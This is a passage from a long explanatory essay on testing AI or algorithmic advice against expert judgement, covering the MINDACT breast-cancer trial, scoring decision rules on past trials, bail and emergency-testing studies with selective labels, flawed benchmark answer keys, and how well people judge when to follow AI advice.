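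Because that test did not use the randomisation, it showed that women who skipped chemotherapy did well, but not whether they would have done better with it. The randomised comparison was a secondary analysis, in which the five-year figure was about 1.5 percentage points higher with chemotherapy. The hazard ratio, which divides the rate of spread or death with chemotherapy by the rate without it, was 0.78, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.21, so chemotherapy might have halved the rate or raised it by a fifth. Cardoso and Curigliano (2018), in *The PROMISe to increase precision in adjuvant therapy for early breast cancer*, weigh the 1.5 points against the harms of chemotherapy, which causes severe heart failure and acute leukaemia, each in about 0.5% of patients.

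*70-gene signature as an aid for treatment decisions in early breast cancer* (Piccart, van 't Veer and colleagues, 2021) reports the longer follow-up, which matters because breast cancer of this type often returns after more than five years. The age comparison below covers the 1,358 women whose tumours were hormone-sensitive and lacked the HER2 protein, the main group for whom doctors use such tests.

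| High clinical risk, low gene-test risk | With chemotherapy | Without | Difference in points at eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,497 women | 92.0% | 89.4% | 2.6 (−0.5 to 5.7) |
| 464 women aged 50 or under | 93.6% | 88.6% | 5.0 (−0.5 to 10.4) |
| 894 women over 50 | 90.2% | 90.0% | 0.2 (−4.0 to 4.4) |

For the whole group, the hazard ratio was now 0.66, with an interval of 0.48 to 0.92, which excludes 1, the value for no effect. This ratio uses events from the entire follow-up, while the 2.6 points are the difference between the two arms at year eight only. There was no difference in overall survival. About 15% of the women assigned chemotherapy and 11% of those assigned none did not follow their assignment. If the assignment affected only the women whose treatment it changed, the 2.6 points correspond to about 3.5 points for them.

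### What MINDACT left open

The main criticism is that the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from chemotherapy. *SEOM clinical guidelines in early stage breast cancer (2018)*, from Spain's society of medical oncology, called the comparison a "secondary underpowered analysis". By the formula above, detecting a difference between 94.5% and 96% takes about 3,150 women per arm, and MINDACT had about 750. Only 22% of the women enrolled belonged to this group, so a large enough trial would have needed to enrol about 28,000. Cardoso and Curigliano say that a trial designed around this comparison would have been financially and logistically impossible. Focusing on disagreements makes a trial much smaller, but detecting a small difference between two good outcomes can still take more patients than a trial can enrol.

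The age difference is less certain than its influence on practice suggests. *Multigene signatures for early breast cancer in clinical practice* describes the 5-point benefit in younger women as significant and reports that American guidelines do not recommend the test for them. The interval around the hazard ratio for younger women only just excludes 1 (0.54, interval 0.30 to 0.98). To show that age matters, the trial would have to show that the benefit differs between the two age groups. The benefit was 5.0 points in younger women and 0.2 in older women, a difference of 4.8 with a standard error of about 3.5, so chance could easily account for it.

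A separate trial, RxPONDER, makes the age difference more believable. It tested chemotherapy in women with low scores on another gene test, Oncotype DX. *Gene expression profiling tests to guide adjuvant chemotherapy decisions* (Cooper, Nalbant and colleagues, 2025) reports that chemotherapy reduced distant recurrence over five years by 2.4 percentage points in women who had not reached menopause, but did not reduce it in women who had. A plausible mechanism is that chemotherapy can shut down the ovaries, depriving the tumour of hormones. If that explains the benefit, younger women might get it from drugs that suppress the ovaries directly, and the gene test's result would have been correct in indicating that they did not need chemotherapy itself. Neither trial can confirm this.

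In the other kind of disagreement, where the gene test would add chemotherapy, the 690 women did 1.5 points better with it at eight years (interval −2.9 to 5.9). We can apply the earlier identity to the whole trial. Following the gene test lowers the result by 2.6 points in 22.4% of women and raises it by 1.5 points in 10.3%, a net loss of about 0.4 points. Piccart and colleagues estimated the value of each strategy directly and got the same gap, with 90.9% for the gene test and 91.3% for the clinical assessment. Following the gene test would also reduce the share of women receiving chemotherapy from about 50% to 36%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how a woman weighs a small extra risk of recurrence against the treatment's side effects.

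Cooper and colleagues judged the trial to be at low risk of bias, but noted that it cannot show whether chemotherapy helps women rated high-risk by both methods more than it helps women with a low gene-test result, because the first group were all meant to have it. The gene test clearly identifies women who will do well, but it might not identify those for whom chemotherapy does little. If chemotherapy added only two or three points for every woman at high clinical risk, choosing at random who skipped it would have led to the same small loss.

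A cheaper kind of study measures only whether doctors accept the advice. In the PROMIS study, which Cardoso and Curigliano discuss, doctors received the 70-gene result for 840 patients whose Oncotype DX score was intermediate. The result conflicted with the doctor's original recommendation in 368 cases, and doctors changed their recommendation in 279 of these (76%). Doctors reported greater confidence in 79% of all cases. But the study collected no data on recurrence or survival, so it can't show whether the changes helped patients.

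### Scoring a new rule with an old trial

Kosuke Imai and Michael Lingzhi Li devised a measure that compares a decision rule with a coin. Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, call it the population average prescriptive effect. If a rule π treats a share *p* of people, the measure is

E[Y(π(X))] − *p* E[Y(1)] − (1 − *p*) E[Y(0)],

which is the rule's value minus the average outcome if the same share of people were treated at random. It equals the covariance between the rule's recommendation and the individual effect of treatment, so it is positive only if the rule tends to pick people who benefit more than others.

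Suppose half of all patients are young and half are old, and 50% of each group survive without treatment. A drug raises survival to 80% in the young and 60% in the old.

| Rule | Share treated | Survival | Same share treated at random | Prescriptive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat 40% of the young | 20% | 56% | 54% | +2 points |
| Treat all of the old and 60% of the young | 80% | 64% | 66% | −2 points |

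If the first rule is the experts' and the second is the AI's, the AI would beat the experts by 8 points in a trial while choosing patients worse than chance. Its advantage comes entirely from treating more people, and the hospital could raise survival to 70% by treating everyone. The vasopressin algorithm's advantage may have the same source, since it would have treated far more patients than doctors did. An AI that is said to judge individual cases better should have a positive prescriptive effect. But as this example shows, the prescriptive effect is a poor way to choose between two rules that treat very different shares of people. In that case, the overseer should compare the rules' values.

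Researchers can estimate both quantities from a trial that finished before the AI existed, provided it assigned the treatment at random and recorded the facts the AI needs. They run the AI on each participant's data from before treatment and look at those who happened to receive what it recommends. If Tᵢ is 1 for treated participants and 0 for the others, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the sizes of the two arms, the estimated value of the rule is

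V̂ = (1/*n*₁) Σ YᵢTᵢπ(Xᵢ) + (1/*n*₀) Σ Yᵢ(1 − Tᵢ)(1 − π(Xᵢ)).

This is importance sampling again, but the researchers set the treatment probabilities, so they don't have to estimate them or worry about how what the doctors noticed affected treatment. The estimate is unbiased regardless of how the AI works or how bad its advice is. To compare the AI with experts, researchers also need to know what the experts would have chosen for each participant. Researchers running an ordinary drug trial have no reason to record those choices, but a written guideline can sometimes stand in for them, as the clinical formula did in MINDACT.

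Li and Imai (2024), in *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning*, show that a new trial in which some patients are treated as the AI recommends can be less precise than an ordinary randomised trial. With 1,000 patients, the new trial might treat 500 according to the AI's rule and randomly assign the other 500 to treatment or no treatment, leaving 250 in each of those groups. An ordinary trial would have 500 treated and 500 untreated, and all of them would help to estimate both the rule's value and the random comparison. Li and Imai prove that the ordinary trial estimates the prescriptive effect more precisely when the groups are split equally like this, the rule is right on average and the outcomes are rescaled to centre on zero. They caution that other splits might reverse the result.

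The ordinary trial can also test any number of rules, although the best score among many candidates will be partly due to luck. If researchers train the AI on the same trial, they should score it only on participants it has not learned from. For example, they can divide the participants into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and rotate. The average score estimates how well the algorithm's rules typically perform when it learns from four-fifths of the data. The rule that the hospital installs may be somewhat better or worse.

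### When the model changes before the trial ends

MINDACT took nine years from its first patient to its first results, and the gene test stayed the same throughout. Developers often replace an AI model within months, so a trial may end up testing a version that nobody uses any more. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called BRIDGE for this situation. It applies to models that flag high-risk patients for an intervention. The trial then randomly selects which flagged patients receive it.

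Researchers first run the new model on the participants of the old model's trial. If both models flag a patient, the old result counts towards the new trial. Researchers then recruit patients whom only the new model flags, and top up the other group if it is too small. If *c* is the share of the new model's high-risk patients whom the old model also flagged, the effect of the intervention is

*c* × (effect where both flag) + (1 − *c*) × (effect where only the new model flags).

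Nercessian and colleagues simulated a trial of extra MRI scans for women whom a model called Mirai rates at high risk of breast cancer. They assumed that 2% of these women would develop advanced cancer and that MRI would cut this by 30%. A conventional trial would need 20,392 women. An earlier model had flagged 46.6% of the women in Mirai's top 5%, so a completed trial of that model could supply 9,503 of them and save about $2.85 million in scans. The saving depends on both models being trained to predict the same thing. An older model trained to assess breast density flagged only 2.5% of Mirai's high-risk women.

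The old results are usable only if similar patients would have similar outcomes in both trials. The two trials need comparable patients, the same outcome measure and the same intervention, and doctors must follow the models' advice to the same extent. Nercessian and colleagues give the example of tamoxifen. If more high-risk women now take it to prevent cancer, fewer will develop cancer, and the old results will no longer apply to them.

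BRIDGE saves money on the patients about whom the models agree, so it provides the least evidence about the new model where its advice differs from the old model's. In the simulation, the trial has 80% power to detect an average reduction of 30% across all flagged women, but only about 53% power to detect the same reduction among those whom only Mirai flags. A positive average could therefore come largely from women the old model would also have flagged. An overseer comparing the two models would need the result for the newly flagged women, and the trial would have to be larger to make that result reliable.

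### Trials in a single patient

All of these trials estimate averages over groups, whereas an N-of-1 trial tests the advice on the patient it concerns. Suppose an AI recommends an unusual drug for someone's chronic nerve pain and the specialist prefers the standard one. The patient takes each drug for two weeks, in random order, and repeats the pair several times, recording the pain every day. Ideally, a pharmacist prepares identical capsules so that neither patient nor doctor knows which drug is in use.

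Repetition is necessary because pain varies from one fortnight to the next. If the drugs are equally good, one of them will still come out ahead in all *k* pairs with probability 2 × (1/2)^*k*. That is 25% for three pairs and 3% for six, so a simple count of wins needs six pairs, or 24 weeks, to meet the usual 5% standard. Analysing the size of the differences can shorten the trial if the differences are large and consistent. A single switch between drugs proves very little, since patients often change treatment when they feel worst and would have improved anyway.

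The method requires a condition that is stable enough to return to roughly the same state in each period. The treatments must also work and wear off quickly. If half of a drug leaves the body each day, about 3% remains after five days, so researchers can ignore the first five days of each period. If a drug takes two months to work, six pairs of periods would take two years. The outcome must also happen often. An N-of-1 trial can test whether a statin gives one person muscle pain, but not whether it prevents that person's heart attack. It could measure cholesterol instead, but the AI and the specialist may disagree about whether lower cholesterol would help this patient.

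Giving one patient each treatment in turn cannot test an irreversible choice, such as whether to remove a breast, because the patient cannot return to their original condition before the second treatment. Where the method works, the result applies to the patient's condition during the trial and may no longer hold if the disease progresses.

### Randomising when only the AI dissents

Doctors owe each patient the treatment they believe is best, so choosing it at random needs an ethical justification. The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman gave the standard one in 1987. He argued that a trial can be ethical even if each doctor has a preference, as long as the expert community as a whole is divided about which treatment is better, a condition he called clinical equipoise. MINDACT easily met this condition. Oncologists were already worried about overtreatment, earlier studies of stored tumours had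 supported the gene test, and the planners debated the design for more than two years. Cardoso and Curigliano take the high compliance as a sign that doctors and patients accepted the design, although women who objected could have declined to enrol.

Freedman's test allows a trial only when the expert community is divided, so a trial looks unethical when every expert would make the same choice and only an AI disagrees. But how much the experts' agreement should count depends on the evidence behind it. It should count for a great deal if they have seen both treatments succeed and fail in such patients. If they have hardly ever tried the alternative, their agreement may reflect habit, and past records can mislead them, as they did over hormone replacement therapy.

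It seems reasonable to test the AI's advice only after some experts find the case for it persuasive. They could examine the AI's record in earlier disagreements, the results of re-scored trials, and any known mechanism. If a substantial minority then thinks the advice might be right, the community is divided in Freedman's sense, and a trial can go ahead with the patients' informed consent. The drawback is that the most surprising correct advice will be the hardest to get tested, because it will persuade the fewest experts.

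If the AI's choice raised mortality from 20% to 25%, a trial arm of 900 patients would have 45 extra deaths. If it instead lowered mortality to 15% but the hospital system never tested it, 500 patients would die avoidably for every 10,000 such cases, which could be a single year's caseload. The benefit to future patients does not entitle anyone to impose the risk on present ones, but it is a reason to look for a trial design that participants could accept.

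A trial can give the AI's choice to only one patient in five. It then needs about 2,630 patients instead of 1,800, but about 530 receive the disputed treatment instead of 900. An independent committee can also examine the results at intervals and stop the trial if patients in one arm are clearly doing worse. Testing can begin with disagreements where a mistake would be reversible.

Letting doctors withdraw any patient they feel sure about is a safeguard with a greater drawback. It protects patients if the doctors are right, but it removes the sharpest disagreements from the trial. A favourable result would then apply only to cases in which the doctors had some doubt, and the hospital would still have no evidence about the advice they rejected most firmly.

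## When the experts' own judgement is the answer key

Testing an AI on cases that experts have already judged is much cheaper than running a trial. Evaluators count how often the AI gives the same answer as the experts, so every correct divergence counts as an error. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the AI was right in 90% of cases and the experts in 85%, and they disagreed in 22%. Scored against the experts' answers, that AI would appear only 78% accurate. A perfect AI would score 85%, and one that gave the experts' answer every time, mistakes included, would score 100%.

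*Machine learning for healthcare that matters* points out that using clinicians' judgement as the answer key makes their current performance a ceiling. It recommends predicting outcomes such as death or reported pain wherever possible. Using outcomes is also difficult, because an expert's decision can determine which ones are observed.

### Asking patients instead of radiologists

Radiologists grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis from X-rays. Some racial and socioeconomic groups report more pain than others even when their knees have the same grade. In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues asked whether the X-rays contain signs of pain that the grades miss. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they trained a neural network on data from 2,877 people to predict the pain score patients gave for each knee, and tested it on another 1,295 people. During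 training, the network also learned to predict 19 radiological features, so the researchers used radiologists' knowledge without treating it as the final answer.

*Assessing Pain Research* reports that the network predicted patients' pain 61% better than traditional measures did and accounted for about five times as much of the racial gap in pain. If the researchers had scored the network by its agreement with radiologists, they would have counted this additional information as error.

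*Machine learning for healthcare that matters* goes further and describes the racial disparities as eliminated, but the fivefold figure doesn't imply that. If the grades accounted for 10% of the gap, for example, the network would account for 50% and leave half unexplained. Predicting pain also doesn't establish which patients an operation would help.

### Errors in the answer key

In physics, experts can check a disputed answer by working through the problem again. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists and compared AI systems' final answers with the specialists' own. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, but the researchers had at first marked several of those answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, subtle errors turned up in the original solutions, and in every such case the specialists' corrected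 solution agreed with the AI's.

The answers were hard to guess, so a specialist who corrects a mistake and arrives at the AI's number has probably found the right one. But Chandra and colleagues do not report how many such cases there were or describe any blinding. A specialist who knows the AI's number may stop looking for errors after reaching it. Rechecking the mismatches also misses any problem where the specialist and the AI made the same mistake. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to help solve their problems, which makes a shared mistake more likely.

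*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit. The team ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on 502 questions from four physics benchmarks, and the benchmarks' own graders rejected 250 of its answers. Physics PhD students then reviewed all 250.

| Reviewers' verdict | Rejected answers |
|---|---|
| The question or its reference answer was flawed | 143 |
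| The AI was right, but the grader did not recognise its answer | 95 |
| The AI was wrong | 12 |

Some of the flaws were elementary. One reference answer gave −√2 for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, where the correct answer was 2 − √2. In other cases, a grader rejected a correct formula because the AI had arranged its terms differently.

Some of the 143 flawed questions had no single correct answer, so these figures do not mean that the AI was right 238 times. The reviewers saw an AI-generated preliminary review of each case, which may have influenced them. Two reviewers looked at 196 of the cases and chose different verdicts in 56. In 22 of those, they disagreed about whether the AI was at fault. A third reviewer settled each dispute.

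Ansari and colleagues did not have the official answers for another benchmark, CritPt, so specialists derived their own. The specialists could use AI tools but were responsible for verifying the results themselves. The model scored 83% on 56 problems when graded against these answers, with the questions still in their original wording. The published score on all 70 problems was 32%.

Checking only the disagreements is enough to compare an AI with experts, but it makes both look slightly more accurate than they are. In the yes-or-no example, both are wrong, and therefore agree, in 15 of 1,000 cases. A perfect adjudicator who saw only the 220 disagreements would put the AI's accuracy at 91.5% instead of 90%, and the experts' at 86.5% instead of 85%. The difference of 5 percentage points would still be correct.

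### Outcomes that the decision hides

As with parole, when a judge detains a defendant, nobody can learn whether the defendant would have returned to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that it is often overlooked in comparisons of humans with statistical models. It is related to confounding, but here the records contain no relevant outcome for the people the judge detained.

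*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of judges who can see gang tattoos that the records omit. Suppose 100 young defendants look alike in the records and 30 of them have a gang tattoo. The judge detains those 30 and releases the other 70, of whom seven, or 10%, miss their court date. A researcher who assumes that the detained defendants would have behaved like the released ones will expect three of the 30 to miss court. The true number might be 15, and then an AI that recommended releasing everyone would look much safer than it is.

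Differences between judges can help recover the missing outcomes. Suppose similar groups of defendants come before three judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of them, and 10%, 12% and 14% of those released miss court. If the trend continued, a judge who released everyone would see 16% miss court. For every 100 defendants, the strictest judge releases 70, of whom seven miss court. The 30 this judge detains would therefore account for the other nine of the 16, a rate of 30%.

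This calculation works only if the judges see similar defendants and the trend continues beyond the most lenient judge. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used the nearly random assignment of New York bail judges to correct algorithms for missing outcomes, and found that the corrected algorithms predicted more accurately. Researchers can also use such estimates to score judges who override an algorithm, by comparing their results with the algorithm's estimated results at the same release rate.

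### Lenient and strict judges

Kleinberg and colleagues had records of 758,027 New York City defendants from 2008 to 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date, so the researchers trained their algorithm to predict that. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants the algorithm rated in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. These defendants were evidently risky, as the algorithm predicted, but the judges might have known this and released them anyway because they were reluctant to jail anyone.

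The researchers compared judges with different release rates to distinguish mistakes from a high threshold for detention. Cases went to whichever judge was working, so judges in the same courthouse, month and day of the week saw similar defendants on average. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the stricter judges had ranked defendants as the algorithm did, all of their additional detentions could have come from the riskiest 12%, but only a third did.

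The researchers then took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and simulated detaining those the algorithm rated riskiest, until the release rate matched the stricter judges' rate. They knew how all of these defendants had behaved, so they didn't have to estimate any outcomes. The stricter judges had 9.9% fewer missed court dates than the most lenient ones. Detaining the same number of additional people in order of predicted risk would have produced 20.1% fewer. The algorithm could also have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by raising the detention rate by 2.8 percentage points instead of 6.6.

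This method tests only disagreements in which the algorithm would detain someone whom a lenient judge released. The rule it evaluates adds the algorithm's detentions to those the lenient judges made, so some of the credit would belong to the judges if they were unusually good at noticing risks that the records omit. To check for this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on defendants released by the lenient judges and used it to predict the behaviour of those released by stricter ones. If the lenient judges had screened out more hidden risks, the model would have underestimated the risk of the stricter judges' releases, but its predictions were about right.

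Letting the algorithm make every decision would also mean releasing people whom judges had detained, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. At first, they assumed they would have behaved like similar defendants who were released. In the published version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimated that the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without increasing detentions, or reduce detentions by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates.

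The working paper also tested a worst case, in which everyone the most lenient judges detained would have missed court. The gains shrank to about 14% fewer missed court dates or 19% fewer detentions. The algorithm still outperformed the judges, largely because most of its advantage comes from detaining high-risk people whom judges released, and whether those people missed court is on record.

Judges may have had other aims, such as preventing violence or avoiding racial disparities. Ranking defendants by their risk of missing court would also have reduced rearrests for violent crime by 15%. The researchers found that a suitably designed rule could reduce racial disparities at the same time. They chose bail because the law defines the judge's task narrowly, and they warn against applying the same reasoning to sentencing, where a judge must also consider factors such as deterrence and remorse.

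### Testing for heart attacks

Emergency doctors create a similar gap in the records when they decide whom to test for a blocked coronary artery. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 visits to a large hospital between 2010 and 2015. They trained an algorithm on two-thirds of the data to predict test results and examined doctors' decisions in the rest.

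For tested patients, the records show whether the test found a blockage. Testing looked worthwhile on average, at $89,714 per year of life saved. But the algorithm could identify patients who were unlikely to benefit, and 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved. An overseer who looked only at the average would have missed the overtesting.

Untested patients have no test results, and their doctors may have had good reasons not to test them. The researchers showed this with electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, which only some patients had. Among the highest-risk untested patients with an ECG, adding it to the algorithm lowered the predicted risk for every patient. The original algorithm had therefore overestimated their risk, and assigning them the test results of similar tested patients would have repeated the error.

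Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked instead at what later happened to untested patients. Those with a high predicted risk had serious heart problems within 30 days at rates well above the threshold at which clinical guidelines recommend testing. A third of these events were fatal. Many of the patients had not received an ECG, which is cheap and harmless, so it is unlikely that doctors had recognised the danger but judged them too frail for invasive treatment.

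The researchers also compared shifts that tested more patients with shifts that tested fewer. Across all patients, arriving on a high-testing shift made no significant difference to health. Among patients with a high predicted risk, those who arrived during the highest-testing shifts had a death rate 2.5 percentage points (32%) lower over the following year.

This comparison assumes that patients who arrive at the same hour and day of the week are similar whichever staff are working. Recorded characteristics were largely balanced across shifts, which supports that assumption. It also assumes that staff who test more don't provide better care in other ways. The lack of a clear benefit among patients in general is some reassurance, but better care might have helped only the sickest. The study provides good evidence that doctors miss some high-risk patients, but how many is much less certain.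 Depending on the policy simulated, the number of patients who should have had a test but didn't was between 15.6% and 99.5% of the number tested.

### Whether experts add anything when they depart from an algorithm

An expert who overrules an algorithm may have noticed something missing from its data. Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether information like this helped judges by training another model to predict what a judge would usually do with each defendant. They released defendants in order of how likely judges were to release them. This imitation of the judges did much better than the judges did. So whatever caused judges to depart from their usual practice, whether a defendant's appearance or the judge's mood, made their decisions worse on balance.

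In the Dane County bail trial, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge a risk formula's recommendation did not make bail decisions more accurate. The formula alone would have made more errors than the judge. They also found that replacing the judge with a large language model would have made decisions less accurate. Dyevre's review of the wider research, *Man and Machine* (2026), concluded that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

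The New York and Dane County studies tested different things. In New York, the researchers trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand local cases and compared it with judges at the same release rate, so any improvement had to come from better choices about whom to detain. The Dane County formula was harsher than the judge in most disagreements, so its errors probably include many unnecessary recommendations of cash bail. The New York study also assumed that judges would follow the algorithm completely. In the Dane County trial, the judge was free to ignore the formula, and even an accurate algorithm doesn't improve decisions if the judge follows its wrong recommendations and rejects its right ones.

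*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for whether experts use information that an algorithm lacks. For example, two patients may have records that are identical in everything the algorithm uses. Doctors admit one and send the other home, and it later turns out that only one of them needed admission. If the doctors know nothing useful beyond those records, they are as likely to have admitted the wrong patient as the right one. The researchers form many such pairs, randomly swap the doctors' decisions within them, and repeat the swapping 1,000 times. If the real decisions are almost always better than the swapped ones, the doctors must have known something more.

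They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors often assess these patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. The score does not include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, among those who needed it | Sent home, among those who did not |
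|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score looks more accurate overall than the doctors. But the cut-off that gives the most correct decisions would mean sending home more than a quarter of the patients who needed to stay, which few hospitals would accept.

Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical scores on all nine facts, swapping the decisions would have changed the number of errors in 44. The doctors had made the better choice in 42 of those 44, compared with about 22 expected by chance. They were clearly using something outside the nine facts, so no algorithm restricted to those facts could fully replace their judgement.

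One weakness is that admission could affect the outcome. Patients counted as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure in hospital, died within 30 days, or returned within 30 days after being sent home. A patient sent home whose bleeding stopped without treatment might have had a procedure if admitted, and would then have counted as needing admission. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist usually decides whether to do the procedure, which reduces the problem, but they acknowledge that their test does not account for decisions that change outcomes.

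The doctors' result is compatible with that of the New York judges. Experts can have useful private information and still do worse than an algorithm because they weigh the recorded facts badly or decide inconsistently. The imitation of the judges shows that their departures did harm on balance, though some may have been well founded. Where experts have information that an AI lacks, an overseer may do better by combining their judgements with the AI's than by always relying on one or the other.

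An AI that reads a patient's full notes uses far more than nine facts, so hardly any two patients will match on all of them. Researchers can instead pair patients for whom the AI made the same prediction, which tests whether experts add anything to that AI's predictions. Experts who pass this test can still be wrong when they disagree with the AI, and they may fail it only because there were too few pairs to detect what they know.

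### Checking a hospital's disagreements

Suppose a hospital wants to check an AI that recommends admitting some patients with chest symptoms whom its physicians would send home. The hospital should start with an outcome it can observe whether or not the patient was admitted. Death within 30 days is suitable if the hospital has access to death records. A heart attack diagnosed on the ward is unsuitable because staff look for heart attacks more carefully in admitted patients.

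Some disagreements, such as whether an X-ray showed an early sign of heart failure, have no later outcome to settle them. The hospital can ask two uninvolved specialists to write down their answers independently. They then see the AI's answer and the physician's in random order and in the same format, since the wording could reveal which is which. A third specialist settles any dispute. The hospital should include some cases in which the AI and the physician agreed, to estimate how often both were wrong as well. Blinding prevents the specialists from favouring their colleagues, but it does not correct mistakes that the whole profession makes.

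Differences in how often physicians admit patients can provide evidence about whether admission helps. Suppose physicians on some shifts admit 60% of the patients whom the AI would admit, and physicians on other shifts admit 40%. If 7% of these patients die within 30 days on the first kind of shift and 8% on the second, then 20 additional admissions per 100 patients prevent one death, so each additional admission lowers the risk of death by 5 percentage points on average. This assumes that the two kinds of shift have similar patients and differ only in how many are admitted. With 2,000 patients on each kind of shift, the standard error of that estimate is about 4 points, so the hospital would probably need to pool its records with other hospitals.

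The estimate applies only to patients whose admission depended on who was working, and not to those whom every physician would have sent home.

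## Whether human reviewers can tell good divergent advice from bad

Past disagreements between an AI and experts show only how often each was right on average, so someone still has to decide whether to follow the AI's advice for each new patient. Usually, a doctor sees the advice and accepts or rejects it. This protects patients only if doctors are more likely to accept correct advice than incorrect advice.

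*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure appropriate reliance on AI, calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. A doctor can avoid over-reliance by rejecting all advice, or under-reliance by accepting all of it, without judging any of it. Measuring a reviewer's judgment therefore requires both the share of right advice they follow and the share of wrong advice they follow. If both shares rise together, the reviewer has merely become more willing to follow the AI.

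People may follow more of an AI's right advice because they are more willing to follow its advice in general, not because they judge it better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. They chose the cars so that the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. People who saw only the AI's verdict followed 67.8% of the right advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice. Another group also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, with a written explanation for each. They followed 77.4% of the right advice and 64.6% of the wrong advice.

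The fuller display raised people's accuracy from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because most of the advice was right. They would have scored 75% by always following it. Seeing the two separate verdicts agree made people more likely to follow the AI, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right. When the verdicts conflicted, people's decisions did not change.

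### What people do when the AI contradicts them

The best evidence on disagreements comes from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths in colonoscopy videos, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. The AI was right and the person wrong in 21% of all cases, and the reverse in 13%. When only the AI was right, people adopted its answer just 34% of the time, but when only the person was right, they kept their answer 80% of the time.

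Berger and colleagues compared this with a method in which nobody sees any advice. One person and the AI judge the case separately, and if they disagree, a second person's judgement breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this by pairing judgements people had made without AI. The second person gave the AI's answer in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, and a different answer in 47% of those where it was wrong.

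| Who settles the disagreement | Correct when the AI is right | Correct when the AI is wrong | Correct in all disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, without advice | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| The first person, after seeing the advice | 34% | 80% | 52% |
| A second person, judging independently | 71% | 47% | 62% |
| The AI | 100% | 0% | 62% |

The last column is calculated from the study's rounded averages. For people who see the advice, for example, it is (21 × 0.34 + 13 × 0.80) / 34, or 52%. Seeing the advice helps people, but they would do even better if they always followed it.

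To separate willingness from judgement, Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. If H is the share of right advice people follow and F is the share of wrong advice they follow, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The discrimination score, d′, is zero for someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often. The bias score, c, is positive for someone who tends to reject advice and negative for someone who tends to accept it.

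The independent second person is hardly any better than people who see the advice at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones (d′ of 0.48 versus 0.43), but agrees with the AI much more often (c of −0.31 versus 0.63). That raises accuracy because the AI is right in most of these disagreements. The d′ and c values are calculated from the rounded averages.

People who see the advice could also improve by accepting more of it, but only up to a point. With a d′ of 0.43 and the best possible c, they would follow about 91% of the right advice and 82% of the wrong advice. They would then be correct in 63% of disagreements, just 1 percentage point more than if they always followed the AI. To do much better, they would have to get better at telling when the AI is wrong.

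The adoption rates are approximate. For four of the ten datasets, the researchers inferred them by comparing people who saw the advice with people who did not. They also counted the AI's answer as wrong whenever it was "unsure", and in a dataset of news headlines it gave that answer for 65% of the true ones. An "unsure" answer is easy to disregard, so the 80% may overstate how well people resist a confident error.

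### What an independent second opinion adds

On these averages, adding a second person does not make decisions more accurate than following the AI, but it does help show which cases are uncertain. By the same calculation, the chance that the AI is right rises from 62% to 68% if the second person agrees with it, and falls to 50% if the second person disagrees. In the latter case, a majority vote would side with the two people, whereas a hospital that knows the odds are even can order another test or consult a third doctor.

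A second person is most useful when nobody knows whether the AI or the people are more accurate. In one of the datasets, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative. They were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. If all errors were independent, the AI would be right in 42% of disagreements and a second person in 88%. In another dataset, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy, compared with 87% for the AI. Under the same assumption, the AI would be right in 87% of disagreements and a second person in 51%. Real errors overlap, but the difference between these tasks shows why a pooled average is a poor guide to any one task.

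When the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker method's final answers were correct about 12 percentage points less often than those of people who saw the advice, a drawback that can't be seen in the method's average accuracy. If following a confident error could kill a patient, while rejecting good advice would only delay treatment, an overseer might prefer the stubbornness of the people who saw the advice.

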